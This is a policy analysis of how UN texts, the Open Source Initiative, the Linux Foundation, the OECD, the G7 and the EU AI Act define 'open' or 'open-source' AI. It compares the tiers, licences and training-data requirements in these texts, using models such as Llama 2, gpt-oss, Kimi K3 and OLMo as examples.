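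The "do no harm" condition for digital public goods is difficult to apply to general-purpose models. With a crop-disease model, an assessor can check whether the developer obtained the photographs lawfully and whether wrong answers would hurt farmers. A general-purpose model can help one person write a school textbook and another write a fraudulent email. No such model qualifies if harm by any user counts, but nearly all do if the condition covers only harm that the developer intended or built in. Member states did not choose between these readings or appoint anyone to do so. The software definition of open source also bars licences from restricting the purposes of use. "Do no harm" is compatible with that rule only if it is a test for recognising a model as a digital public good, and not a term that binds the model's users.

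The Compact mentions open models twice more. Member states commit, by 2030, to develop and maintain "safe and secure" open-source software and other open resources, including AI models, for the benefit of society. In the part on AI governance, they promise partnerships that give developing countries more access to resources, including "open artificial intelligence models and systems, open training data and compute". Retraining a model takes all three, and none of the four summit declarations lists them together as open resources. However, the Compact does not mention weights or set licence terms for "open", so a state could argue that a model under a restrictive licence still counts.

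In a statement about its submission to the UN, the Digital Public Goods Alliance (2026), which keeps a register of digital public goods, says the Compact formally recognised these goods as the "backbone of an equitable digital future". In the Compact itself, the member states make the milder claim that these goods empower people and can facilitate cooperation and investment.

### Three General Assembly resolutions

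The Assembly adopted two general resolutions on AI in the months before the Compact, both by consensus. The United States led the first, resolution 78/265 of March 2024, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. China led the second, resolution 78/311 of July 2024, on helping countries build AI capacity. Each government co-sponsored the other's text.

Both resolutions are about access. States resolve to close the gap between countries that have AI and those that do not, through training, technical help, finance and the transfer of technology. Neither resolution defines open source or sets a rule on releasing model weights. In the Chinese-led text, "open" also refers to trade. States call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", meaning one in which foreign firms can buy and sell, and a country could fully provide this without anyone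 publishing a model. China had an obvious interest in the phrase because its companies face American limits on the export of advanced chips.

The third resolution, 79/325, established an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all member states, and made openness one of its subjects. The General Assembly adopted it by consensus on 26 August 2025, as the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* records. The last of the seven themes for discussion, 4(g), is one the United Nations quotes as "the development of open-source software, open data and open artificial intelligence models". The wording follows the first three items of the Compact's list but omits open standards, open content and the condition about harm. A subject for discussion needs conditions less than a commitment does, but quoting 4(g) alone leaves out the conditions governments had attached a year earlier.

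### What became of the theme in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. Beforehand, the UN had invited governments, companies and other organisations to choose up to four of the seven themes as priorities for urgent action. Two groups with little else in common left openness out of their top four. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026), a trade body for technology companies, chose safety, capacity-building, the wider implications of AI and compatibility between national rules. A civil-society submission published by the Centre for Communication Governance explains the choice of safety, capacity-building, compatible rules and human rights. By contrast, ORBICOM (2026), a network of university chairs in communication, asked for "open technological ecosystems" to be a cluster of its own. These three submissions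 are too few to show what most respondents wanted.

The Dialogue's Co-Chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, grouped the seven themes into four clusters. They put theme 4(g), which includes open models, in a cluster called "Bridging AI divides", together with capacity-building and access to AI applications. This made sense for an organisation concerned with development, but it also gave priority to openness as access. If the Co-Chairs had put open models in the safety cluster, delegates would have had more reason to discuss what happens when anyone can download one.

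At the start of the discussion of this cluster, an official from the UN's disaster-reduction office told delegates that countries should be able to develop, adapt, evaluate and govern AI as well as use it, and should not come to depend on technologies "that cannot be interrogated, adapted, or governed" (United Nations, 2026, automatic transcript). That is a good argument for releasing weights and documentation, although the official did not put it in those terms. The session's Senegalese co-chair also wanted every country to build its own capability and adapt AI to its priorities.

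Félix Ulloa, the vice-president of El Salvador, then addressed the same theme with different kinds of examples. The government had handed out more than 1.2 million laptops and tablets to pupils, who use Google Classroom every day, though some in mountain areas with poor connections had played solitaire instead. It had also agreed with Elon Musk on free use of xAI's system as a tutor for each pupil in state schools. Google Classroom and xAI's system both run on a company's terms. They may be excellent for the pupils, and they give El Salvador access on a scale that a download alone could not, but they are close to the dependence that the disaster-reduction official had just warned about.

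The Co-Chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. It has limited weight because the Dialogue produces nothing binding and, as Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out, states did not negotiate the summary. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's office for digital technologies (UN ODET), lists the four areas in which the Co-Chairs saw views converging: AI's promise and wider effects, the divides between countries, human rights (especially the protection of children), and the need for cooperation. Open-source software, open data and open models are not named in any of them. The closest phrase is "access to relevant technologies and resources", which appears under the divides between countries.

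The Co-Chairs went beyond access in one respect, by insisting that countries build "capacity, not access alone". CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports the same emphasis on being able to develop, shape and govern AI. Open release can help build this capacity, since people learn to build models partly by taking existing ones apart. However, the Co-Chairs left open release out of their headline findings, although the Assembly had put it on the agenda.

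The table applies the report's three tests to these texts.

| Text | Does it name components? | Does it state terms? | Does it state limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No | No | No |
| Seoul government texts, 2024 | No, apart from datasets shared between institutes | No | No |
| Paris statement, 2025 | No: "open" describes AI as a whole | No | No |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | In part: "open-source AI applications" | No, beyond what "open-source" implies | Only "where appropriate" |
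| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | In part: software, data, AI models; not weights | No | In part: privacy, law and "do no harm" |
| Resolution 79/325, 2025 | In part: software, data, AI models | No | No |

### Does agreement among rivals need a vague word?

Diplomats can reasonably defend leaving "open" undefined. A consensus text needs every government's acceptance, and each can refuse a phrase that would harm its interests. Any exact definition of open AI would harm someone's. If it required training data, it would exclude models from countries whose companies publish only weights. A promise to release weights would alarm security officials, while an explicit right to withhold them would alarm countries that rely on models built elsewhere. Leaving the term undefined avoids these disputes, keeps rivals talking, and gives officials an agreed phrase on which to base a programme or, later, a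 more exact text.

The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes the same difficulty at the UN. Having every country present gives the Dialogue its legitimacy, but also makes it hard to get beyond "the lowest common denominator". The statements in Geneva differed on human rights, for example. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found no reference to human rights in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay all wanted AI grounded in human rights law. Universal access to the technology was the theme that recurred across these divisions and seemed most likely to produce commitments.

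The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described two kinds of partial agreement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). People often agree on what to do in a particular case while disagreeing about why, and they can also accept a broad principle while disagreeing about the cases it covers, as people do when they draft a constitution. Agreement on "open" AI is of the second kind. A constitution can work despite its broad phrases because courts later decide the cases, but no court or agency will decide what "open-source AI applications" means in the New Delhi Declaration.

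Critics can therefore object that a phrase everyone can sign doesn't commit anyone to anything, and they are right about the New Delhi declaration. One government that endorsed it could forbid its companies to publish the weights of advanced models, on the grounds that release was not appropriate. Another could buy its schools subscriptions to a foreign chatbot and call that an accessible approach. A third could pay a university to release a model with all its data. It would have the most natural claim to be following the declaration, but it would have been just as free to do nothing. The endorsers have conceded only that open-source applications can sometimes help AI spread, which hardly anyone disputed.

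It is less clear that the vagueness secured the American and Chinese signatures. By 2026, both governments favoured open models in their national policies, so neither had much reason to refuse a favourable mention of open source. China hosts the World AI Conference, and Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) includes a point that begins "Open source and openness are vital". The United States had also declined to sign in Paris, where "open" was even vaguer.

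Other parts of the New Delhi text probably did more to persuade the United States to endorse it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, and the endorsers refer to "respecting national sovereignty" and to "industry-led voluntary measures" on security. A government opposed to international regulation of AI had little to fear from this language. "Where appropriate" may have reassured another government worried about misuse, though the surviving draft does not show who asked for it.

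Several agreements also show that a broad consensus can be specific. In 2021, UNESCO's member states, which then included China but not the United States, agreed on a detailed definition of open science. Both countries accepted the Global Digital Compact's list of open resources, which includes AI models and training data. The companies in Seoul reached agreement by being more exact, since the words "proprietary and unreleased" made clear which weights their promise covered. But none of these texts obliged a country to give a rival a valuable model. The need for consensus therefore seems a good explanation of why governments have not committed to releasing models, but a poor one of why they have not defined "open". They could have defined the term and still left every government free to decide whether to release anything.

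Signing the same sentence did not bring the United States and China closer on AI more generally. In July 2026, five months after the New Delhi summit, Brookings gave participants in a dialogue a briefing titled *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

The next opportunity to agree on terms is the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation expects its Co-Chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, to work towards common understandings on priority areas. The submission published by the Centre for Communication Governance suggests starting with a shared vocabulary, so that when one country calls an AI system "high-risk" and another calls it "sensitive", their regulators can tell whether they mean the same thing. The submission does not apply this idea to "open", but a shared definition of the word would fit theme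 4(g) well, and no government would have to release a model to agree to it.

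## Open source, open weights and weights available: the attempts at an exact definition

The summit declarations do not define "open", but four other texts, published between March 2024 and May 2026, define it precisely enough to classify real models. Two come from non-profits, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) and the Linux Foundation, and two from the OECD and the G7. They differ mainly on whether a developer must release the training data and whether a model can be "open" if its licence forbids some uses.

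### The Open Source Initiative's definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. According to the OSI's FAQ, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, nobody had a clear idea of the preferred form for making changes to an AI system, so the organisation set out to identify it with volunteers' help.

The Open Source Initiative requires a developer to grant the four freedoms of free software, almost unchanged, and to supply three things:

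- data information, detailed enough for "a skilled person" to "build a substantially equivalent system";
- the complete source code for processing the data, training the system and running it;
- the parameters, meaning the weights and any other settings.

The data information must describe all the training data, including any the developer cannot share. It must also list the publicly available data and the data that third parties supply, and how to obtain each, even if the supplier charges a fee.

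The code needs an OSI-approved licence. For the weights, the OSI asks only for approved "terms", because it does not yet know which legal instrument will keep weights free. A developer may require people who modify the system to release their versions on the same terms.

The requirements are the same whether the developer calls the release a "model" or just "weights". "Open Source weights" must come with data information and the code used to produce them, so a company cannot qualify by posting only a file of weights under a permissive licence.

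Volunteers tested the definition on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible licences, or both. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed under different licences. The OSI does not treat these results as certifications and has said it will not review individual AI systems, so in practice developers decide for themselves whether their systems meet the definition.

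### Must the training data come with the model?

This definition allows a developer to withhold training data and still call the model open source. Many free-software advocates objected during the drafting, and some still do.

Part of the OSI's argument is its volunteers' conclusion that the code for processing data and training a model is more useful for modifying the model than the data itself. With that code and a good description of the data, a hospital could assemble its own patient records in the same structure and train a similar model. Other users could leave out the private part of the data and retrain on the rest.

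The OSI also has a legal argument against requiring developers to release all their training data. Privacy law often forbids a developer to pass on medical records, and copyright law can allow training on a text without allowing anyone to republish it. The European Union's exceptions for text and data mining work this way, according to an article on All Things Open, a site about open-source technology. If "open source" required full release of the data, developers who wanted the label would have to train on less data than their closed competitors. The OSI thinks that would confine open source AI to a tiny niche.

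The case against the OSI's definition is that the public cannot reproduce a model without its data. Kühn (2024) argues this in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, written for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that defends free-software licences. Kühn also objects to how the OSI reached its decision. The OSI did not want a definition that no existing system could meet, and Kühn thinks this gave too much weight to companies that stood to gain from the label. The software definition, by contrast, came at least twelve years after industry had widely adopted free software. Kühn wanted the OSI to publish its text as recommendations instead. Another critic, Tom Calloway, called optional data a "loophole" that would devalue "open source" everywhere else, as quoted in a reader's comment on LWN, a news site for Linux developers.

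Neither side can promise exact reproduction. The OSI notes that even a model's creators struggle to repeat a training run reliably, which weakens the comparison with software, which anyone can rebuild from source. But people may also want the data to check whether it included the questions later used to test the model, or their own private messages, and a developer's description is a poor substitute for inspecting the data. It also seems doubtful that a description alone would let a skilled person build an equivalent system if much of the data was private.

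The OSI's position is easiest to defend for data that the law forbids a developer to share, and much harder to defend for data that a developer could share but would rather keep, such as conversations it paid people to write. In its FAQ, the OSI lists "all legally shareable data" among the things a developer must provide. But the definition itself requires only a description of such data, so a company could keep those conversations private and still comply with the wording.

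OLMo and Pythia come with data, code and weights, according to *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, a post by RedMonk, an analyst firm that studies software developers. A stricter definition would therefore have had at least two candidates, so the worry that no system could meet one also looks overstated. There might have been none, however, if the definition had also required an open licence for every text in the dataset.

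Kühn is more certain that the OSI acted too hastily than about what the right answer is. In the post, Kühn describes publicly available, freely licensed training data as the ideal, but leaves open whether anything less could be acceptable, and predicts that a good answer will take at least a decade. In their June 2026 glossary, Smith and colleagues avoid the dispute by using two labels. They reserve "fully open source AI" for releases with complete training data, and call releases that meet the OSI's Open Source AI Definition "OSAID-compliant".

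### The Linux Foundation's classes

*The Model Openness Framework* (2024), which the Linux Foundation has adopted, predates the OSI's definition by seven months. It sorts releases into three classes by how complete they are:

- Class III, Open Model: the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, test results, a model card and a data card (a short description of the training data);
- Class II, Open Tooling: all of this, plus the code for training, testing and running the model, and the test data;
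- Class I, Open Science: all of this, plus a research paper, the training datasets, the code that prepared them, and copies of the weights saved during training.

Weights posted without documentation get no class. A release whose licence forbids some uses also gets none, because every required component must have an open licence. The one exception is the raw training data in Class I, which may have any licence or none. The developer therefore does not need rights holders' permission to license the data for reuse, but publishing copyrighted text without permission may still be unlawful.

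Later writers often treat these classes as a scale of openness. In November 2026, for example, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* described both this scheme and the OSI's definition as treating openness as a spectrum. The scheme's creators had warned against that reading. In their view, a component is either open or not, depending on its licence, and the classes measure only how complete an open release is.

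They also consider weights to be data and recommend data licences for them. Most developers use software licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which generally do not mention data. The writers worry that a developer could wait until a model was popular and then claim royalties on the weights. No court had tested such a claim.

### Why the OECD prefers "open-weight"

In its August 2025 primer, the OECD calls the term "open-source AI" a "misleading legacy" of software, for two main reasons. First, a model's "source code" could mean the code that trains it, the code that runs it, or both, and a developer can publish either without the other. Second, the weights are not source code, so licences written for source code do not directly apply to them.

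The OECD therefore calls a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can adapt) "open-weight" if people can download at least its weights and run it on their own machines, whatever its licence. The OECD considered licensing important but too complicated, across so many legal systems, to cover in the primer.

This definition is easy to apply, since anyone can check whether a file is available for download. In its market database, the OECD counts a model as open-weight if the developer labels it that way or if it appears on a platform such as Hugging Face, where developers share models. On that basis, about 55% of the models offered commercially in April 2025 were open-weight. This figure does not separate out the models that a company may use for any purpose.

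The primer is less reliable on the OSI's definition. It refers to a "draft", although version 1.0 had come out months earlier, and it quotes the four freedoms but omits the required components, which include training code and information about the data.

### The G7's four principles

In May 2026, under France's presidency, the G7's digital ministers tried to define a set of terms that would cover all these releases. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the ministers' partner, helped draft the text and took part in the negotiations online and in Paris. Its executive director, Duane O'Brien, presented the result to the ministers. In their declaration, the ministers thanked the OSI and "other members of the community" for their contribution.

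The G7 ministers address their Vision to governments, companies, researchers and open-source communities, and set out four principles:

1. AI openness is community-driven. Developers, researchers and companies have shaped the norms of open source, and public authorities should keep working with them on shared standards.
2. AI openness is a spectrum. People should say which degree of openness applies to a model instead of calling it "open" without qualification.
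3. AI has multiple elements. Openness depends on a combination of at least five: use restrictions, weights, deployment code, training code and training data.
4. AI openness needs appropriate labels, which at a minimum name the available components and any restrictions.

The copy of the Vision on the University of Toronto's G7 website omits the list of elements under the third principle, so it is better to cite the version on the Japanese government's site.

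In the first principle, the ministers do not claim the right to decide what "open source" means. They present the typology that follows as an "initial attempt" and encourage G7 members to adopt it as a "shared technical reference".

### The four tiers

Each tier applies only to AI that a developer releases free of charge, and each includes the weights and the deployment code. The tiers differ in the other elements, from most to least open:

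| Tier | Training code | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Required | All of it | Open-source |
| Open Source AI | Required | All of it, or information about any data that is "legally or technically impossible" to share | Open-source |
| Open Weights AI | Not required | Not required | Open-source |
| Weights Available AI | Not required | Not required | Restricts use |

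The typology depends on a nine-entry glossary, which defines an open-source licence as one that permits use, inspection, modification and redistribution "without restrictions". The G7 refers readers to the lists of licences kept by the OSI and the GNU free-software project. Restrictions on use may be commercial, geographical or specific to particular uses.

The broad definition of training code covers the code that filtered the data, the training settings, the testing code and the specification of the architecture, so a company that publishes only a few training scripts does not reach the second tier. The definition of deployment code is looser, and a developer can meet it with whatever makes the model compatible with standard software for running models.

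The remaining entries define an AI model, an AI system, weights, training data, and training data information. The definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's.

The G7 and the OECD now use almost the same term for different things. In the OECD's statistics, "open-weight" covers any model with downloadable weights, while "Open Weights AI" in the G7's typology must also have an open-source licence.

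### Stricter than the OSI, and looser

The second tier, Open Source AI, is the G7's version of the OSI's definition. The OSI considers the criteria broadly the same but acknowledges that the G7 is stricter in one respect. Here the ministers moved some way towards the OSI's critics by requiring developers to release the full training data unless doing so is legally or technically impossible. The company in the earlier example would have to give up the label if it kept its paid-for conversations private merely because it preferred to.

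The G7's definition requires a complete description of the training data only for data the developer withholds, whereas the OSI's always requires one. Someone who downloads several terabytes of text with no account of where it came from may understand it less well than someone who has a good description of it.

The two standards for that description also differ. The G7 copied most of the OSI's wording, including the lists of public and third-party data, but left out the test of whether a skilled person could build a substantially equivalent system. The G7 therefore asks for "sufficiently detailed" information without specifying what the detail should be sufficient for.

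A drafting error weakens this entry further. The published text reads "This must should include", followed by the list of contents. The negotiators seem to have changed the verb and forgotten to delete the old one. A developer that leaves out the provenance of its data loses the label only if "must" is the correct word, because "should" would make the list a recommendation.

### Four releases sorted

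The typology works reasonably well on real models, as long as the licence for each release is clear.

| Release | Components released | Licence | G7 tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (Meta) | Weights, deployment code | Meta's own, with a list of forbidden uses and commercial terms | Weights Available AI |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, August 2025) | Weights, which run in standard software | Apache 2.0 | Open Weights AI |
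| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, July 2026) | Weights, deployment code, technical report, some training infrastructure | Moonshot's own; large hosting businesses need a separate agreement | Weights Available AI |
| OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) | Weights, code, training data | Terms that passed the OSI's 2024 trial | Open Source AI with Open Data, or one tier lower |

Llama 2 misses the higher tiers because of its licence and its unreleased training code. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta's licence restricts some commercial use and incorporates a use policy that forbids harassment, among other things. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Meta has released the code for running its Llama models but not for training them. Meta has published scripts for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further,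 but these are not the original training code. If Meta switched to an open-source licence and changed nothing else, Llama 2 would rise by one tier, to Open Weights.

*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) records that OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0. This standard open-source licence allows any use, so the models reach the Open Weights tier. They go no higher because OpenAI did not release the training code and data. The label depends on the definitions used, as Smith and colleagues put the same release in a category of their own, "partially open".

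Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model at the time. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights, a technical report and "key infrastructure" for training. Moonshot also gives instructions for loading the model with a standard software library.

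The licence places K3 in the lowest tier. Companies may download and modify the model and sell products built on it. But a company that offers K3 to others as an online service must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. Internal use is exempt. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article in Chinese about how developers are tightening their licences, explains that the threshold applies to a company's whole revenue, not just what it earns from K3. A start-up that takes in $19 million entirely from hosting models is exempt, while a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue needs an agreement as soon as it offers K3 to customers.

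Interconnected, a technology blog, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. A Hugging Face user complained that K3 was "not even open weights" under these terms. K3 does qualify as open weights under the OECD's definition, but not under the G7's.

An earlier Moonshot licence is harder to classify. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the July 2025 licence for Kimi K2, which is the MIT licence with an added requirement that the largest commercial users display the name "Kimi K2" in their products. It forbids no use and charges no fee, but it treats large companies differently from everyone else. "Without restrictions" is a strict standard, so Weights Available is probably the right tier.

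A developer's name or country is a poor guide to a model's tier. Huxiu found that Alibaba kept the Apache 2.0 licence for its smaller Qwen3.8-27B model but set a revenue threshold for the larger Qwen3.8-Max. DeepSeek released V4-Pro under the MIT licence, but McDuff and colleagues note that the licences for its V2 and V3 models forbade certain uses. MiniMax loosened its terms from a ban on commercial use for M2.7 to a $20 million threshold for M3, but both models are in the lowest tier.

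OLMo, a research model that the Allen Institute for AI releases with its training data and code, clearly reaches the second tier. Whether it reaches the first depends on what the G7 means by releasing training data under an open-source licence. A developer can license its own work in collecting and cleaning web pages, but it usually has no right to license the pages themselves, which belong to their authors. OLMo belongs in the first tier if a licence for the collection is enough, but hardly any large language model does if every text needs an open licence.

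### A ban on weapons and a complete release

The G7 typology puts a model release in the bottom tier if its licence restricts use. A university's release of a model's weights and all its code and training data, under a licence that prohibits only weapons development, would therefore be in the same tier as a company's release of weights alone under a licence that forbids all commercial use.

BLOOM, which more than 1,000 volunteers helped to build in the BigScience project, is a real case of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives it as an example of a release with weights, data and code but some restrictions on use. Researchers can learn far more from BLOOM than from gpt-oss, yet the G7 ranks gpt-oss higher.

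The result follows from the ministers' description of the spectrum, which runs from weights under restrictive licences to all elements under open licences. A developer can also release everything under a restrictive licence, or very little under a permissive one, and a single scale cannot show both how much is released and on what terms. *The Model Openness Framework* does not classify restricted releases, which loses the same information in another way.

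There is still a good reason for the G7's order. A company that builds a product on a model needs to know that it will not break the licence, and words such as "weapons" or "unethical" invite disputes about what they cover. A model released under Apache 2.0 without the data may well be more useful to such a company than one released with the data under a licence that contains such words.

PEReN, the French government's centre of expertise on digital regulation, prefers highly open models with a licence that "does not allow unethical usage", according to McDuff and colleagues. Such a licence would put a model in the lowest tier of a typology that ministers adopted under a French presidency.

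Such licences are common. McDuff and colleagues examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which nearly 650,000 had a licence. About 12% of the licensed models had terms that restrict behaviour, and 61.5% had standard open-source licences. The researchers also found that when people write their own licence with an online tool, they most often ban deception, illegal acts and malicious software, while bans on warfare are among the least popular.

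They found very few ways to detect whether anyone breaks these terms. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) goes further, arguing that because enforcement is so weak, who can technically obtain the weights matters more than what the licence forbids. A licence is unlikely to stop people who intend to build a weapon, so the difference between the bottom two tiers matters mostly to people who obey the law.

### Who decides what is impossible?

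The strength of the G7's stricter rule on training data depends on its exception, and the ministers let the developer decide when that exception applies. They name no reviewer and do not ask the developer to publish its reasons for using it.

Some cases are easy. A hospital that cannot lawfully publish patient records meets the test, and a company that simply wants to keep a good dataset from its competitors does not. Between these are several common situations:

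- A developer has trained on copyrighted web pages, and the law where it works allows this but not republication. Sharing is then legally impossible there, though perhaps not in another country.
- The law is unclear. The OSI observes that developers often lack certainty that they may pass data on, which is different from knowing that they may not.
- A developer has bought articles from a newspaper under a contract that forbids sharing. The contract makes publication unlawful, but the developer chose to sign it.
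- The dataset is enormous. Hosting it would cost a lot of money, yet expense alone does not make something technically impossible.

A cautious company could claim the exception in all four, and nobody is responsible for challenging the claim. Most large models learn from web pages that other people wrote, so the rule may apply mainly to data that developers created themselves or obtained under open licences. That would still improve on the OSI's wording, because companies increasingly commission their own training data.

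### Releases with no tier

The typology has no tier for hosted access. The OECD includes it on its spectrum, between fully closed and downloadable models, but the G7 starts from weights that people can obtain. The endorsers of the New Delhi declaration might call a free chatbot used by millions of people in poor countries an "accessible AI approach", but it has no tier in the typology. Neither does a model that a company describes in a detailed research paper but keeps on its own servers, although the paper could satisfy UNESCO's idea of open scientific knowledge.

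There is also no tier for a developer that publishes its training code and data but withholds the weights, or for one that sells copies under an open-source licence, a practice free software has always allowed.

Leaving hosted access out seems sensible, because it stops companies from describing an ordinary paid service as slightly open. It also makes clear that some labels are applied too early. Moonshot unveiled K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights for 4 November. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, predicted that it would become the top open-weight model when the weights arrived "under an open license". Until then, the public could not download the model, so it had no tier. TechNode reported on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face (*Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).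 Which tier the model then entered is unclear from the phrase "open license", because people might also use it for K3's licence.

### The definitions against the three tests

| Text | Does it name components? | Does it state terms? | Does it state limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSI definition, 2024 | Yes | Yes: use for any purpose | In part: for data that a developer cannot share |
| *The Model Openness Framework*, 2024 | Yes: 17 of them | Yes: open licences | No: a developer may omit parts and take a lower class |
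| OECD primer, 2025 | Yes: weights | No: the label ignores the licence | Not in the definition |
| G7 Vision, 2026 | Yes: five elements | Yes | In part: for data that is "legally or technically impossible" to share |

All four definitions list components, which none of the summit declarations does in any detail. None of the definitions gives grounds for withholding weights. The Open Source Initiative treats safety as a separate discussion, and the G7 ministers mention dual use in their introduction, but none of their tiers depends on it.

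### Did the G7 reject a yes-or-no definition?

RedMonk reads the Vision as explicitly rejecting any strict division between open and closed AI, and implicitly rejecting existing definitions, including the OSI's. It argues that no single definition could have satisfied both the purists, who point out that nobody can replicate a model without its data, and the pragmatists, who point out that so much text is difficult to license and host. On this reading, the G7 gave up on the argument and made "open weights" the standard term.

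RedMonk tested the typology on 68 models. Twenty-eight were closed, 20 were Open Weights and 20 were Weights Available. None qualified for either of the two open source tiers. IBM had documented its training methods in detail but had not published the code. DeepSeek came closest, having published some of its training code but not the full pipeline. RedMonk concludes that the G7 has both written down the open source definition and made it irrelevant.

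RedMonk sampled only commercially competitive models, so it left out OLMo and Pythia. Its finding is therefore that leading developers do not release open source AI as the G7 defines it, though others may. The upper tiers could still be useful to research funders, who can make full release a condition of a grant whether or not the resulting model is commercially competitive.

The G7 did reject a binary definition of "open", as RedMonk says, but each tier is itself a yes-or-no test, and the distinction between the bottom two depends on the old software question of whether a licence is open source. The G7 rejected the OSI's claim that only one distinction is worth making, but kept most of the OSI's criteria for it. That may explain why the OSI, whose own definition is binary, was happy to help write a document that calls openness a spectrum.

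Everyday usage has changed little so far. In February 2026, before the Vision, *Beyond the Binary* urged developers to say exactly which components they were sharing. In late November, six months after the Vision, People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) said that "open source" in AI mainly means open weights. It called Kimi K3.1 Pro an open-source model and used none of the G7's four labels for it.

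## Open source as a legal category: the European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act exempts some "free and open-source" releases from some of its rules, so whether a model counts as open source helps determine its developer's legal obligations. By contrast, a company that misuses one of the G7's labels breaks no law. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It directly binds companies in every member state and those elsewhere that supply AI to the EU market.

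The Act's binding rules are in its numbered articles. The recitals, explanatory paragraphs before the articles, help courts interpret the rules but create no duties. Much of the detail on open source is in the recitals, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, added more in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces the rules on these models and says it will follow the interpretation in its guidelines.

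### Systems and models

The Act treats AI systems and AI models separately. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot, and a model is the trained component inside it.

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* quotes Article 2(12), which exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act unless they are high-risk, do something that Article 5 prohibits, or are subject to the transparency rules in Article 50. A volunteer who publishes a program for sorting bird photographs therefore has no duties under the Act, but one who publishes a chatbot must make sure people are told that they are dealing with AI. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, so the Act applies to it even if it is open source.

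General-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, have a narrower exemption in Article 53(2). The Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, and it can generate language, or images or video from text. These criteria are only indicative, and a model that can only transcribe speech does not count, however much computing power its developer used.

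Suppliers of parts for high-risk systems normally have to agree in writing to help the system's maker comply with the Act. Recital 89 says people who publish tools and components under an open-source licence should not have to do this, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

### Duties lifted and duties kept

The European Commission's *Article 53*, an official copy of the text as of July 2026, lists four main duties for anyone who places a general-purpose model on the market. Article 54 adds a fifth for developers outside the EU. Developers of a qualifying open-source model are exempt from three of the five, unless the model poses "systemic risk".

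| Duty | Ordinary model | Qualifying open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document the training, testing and evaluation results for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
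| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

Legislators explained in recital 102 that they considered a model to ensure "high levels of transparency and openness" if its developer publishes the weights and information on the architecture and how to use the model. They kept the copyright and summary duties because, according to recital 104, an open-source release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data.

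Published weights are an imperfect substitute for documentation. They let anyone test the model, which is more than most closed developers allow, but they do not show how the developer trained it or what the developer's own tests found. The information on use only has to cover the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limits, and what people need to build it into a product. The authorities may therefore know more about how a closed model was made than about how an open one was.

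### Which licences and business models qualify

The Commission requires an open-source licence to grant all four of these rights: to access, use, modify and redistribute the model. They are close to the four freedoms of free software, although a right of access replaces the freedom to study. Recital 102, in the copy that the German consultancy DATUREX publishes, mentions studying but not training code.

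In the guidelines, the European Commission lists terms that disqualify a licence:

- limits to non-commercial or research use;
- bans on redistribution;
- extra licensing once a user's product passes a certain number of monthly users;
- separate commercial licences for particular uses.

Developers may require others to give credit or to release modified versions on comparable terms. They may also verify who is downloading a model, as long as they do not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.

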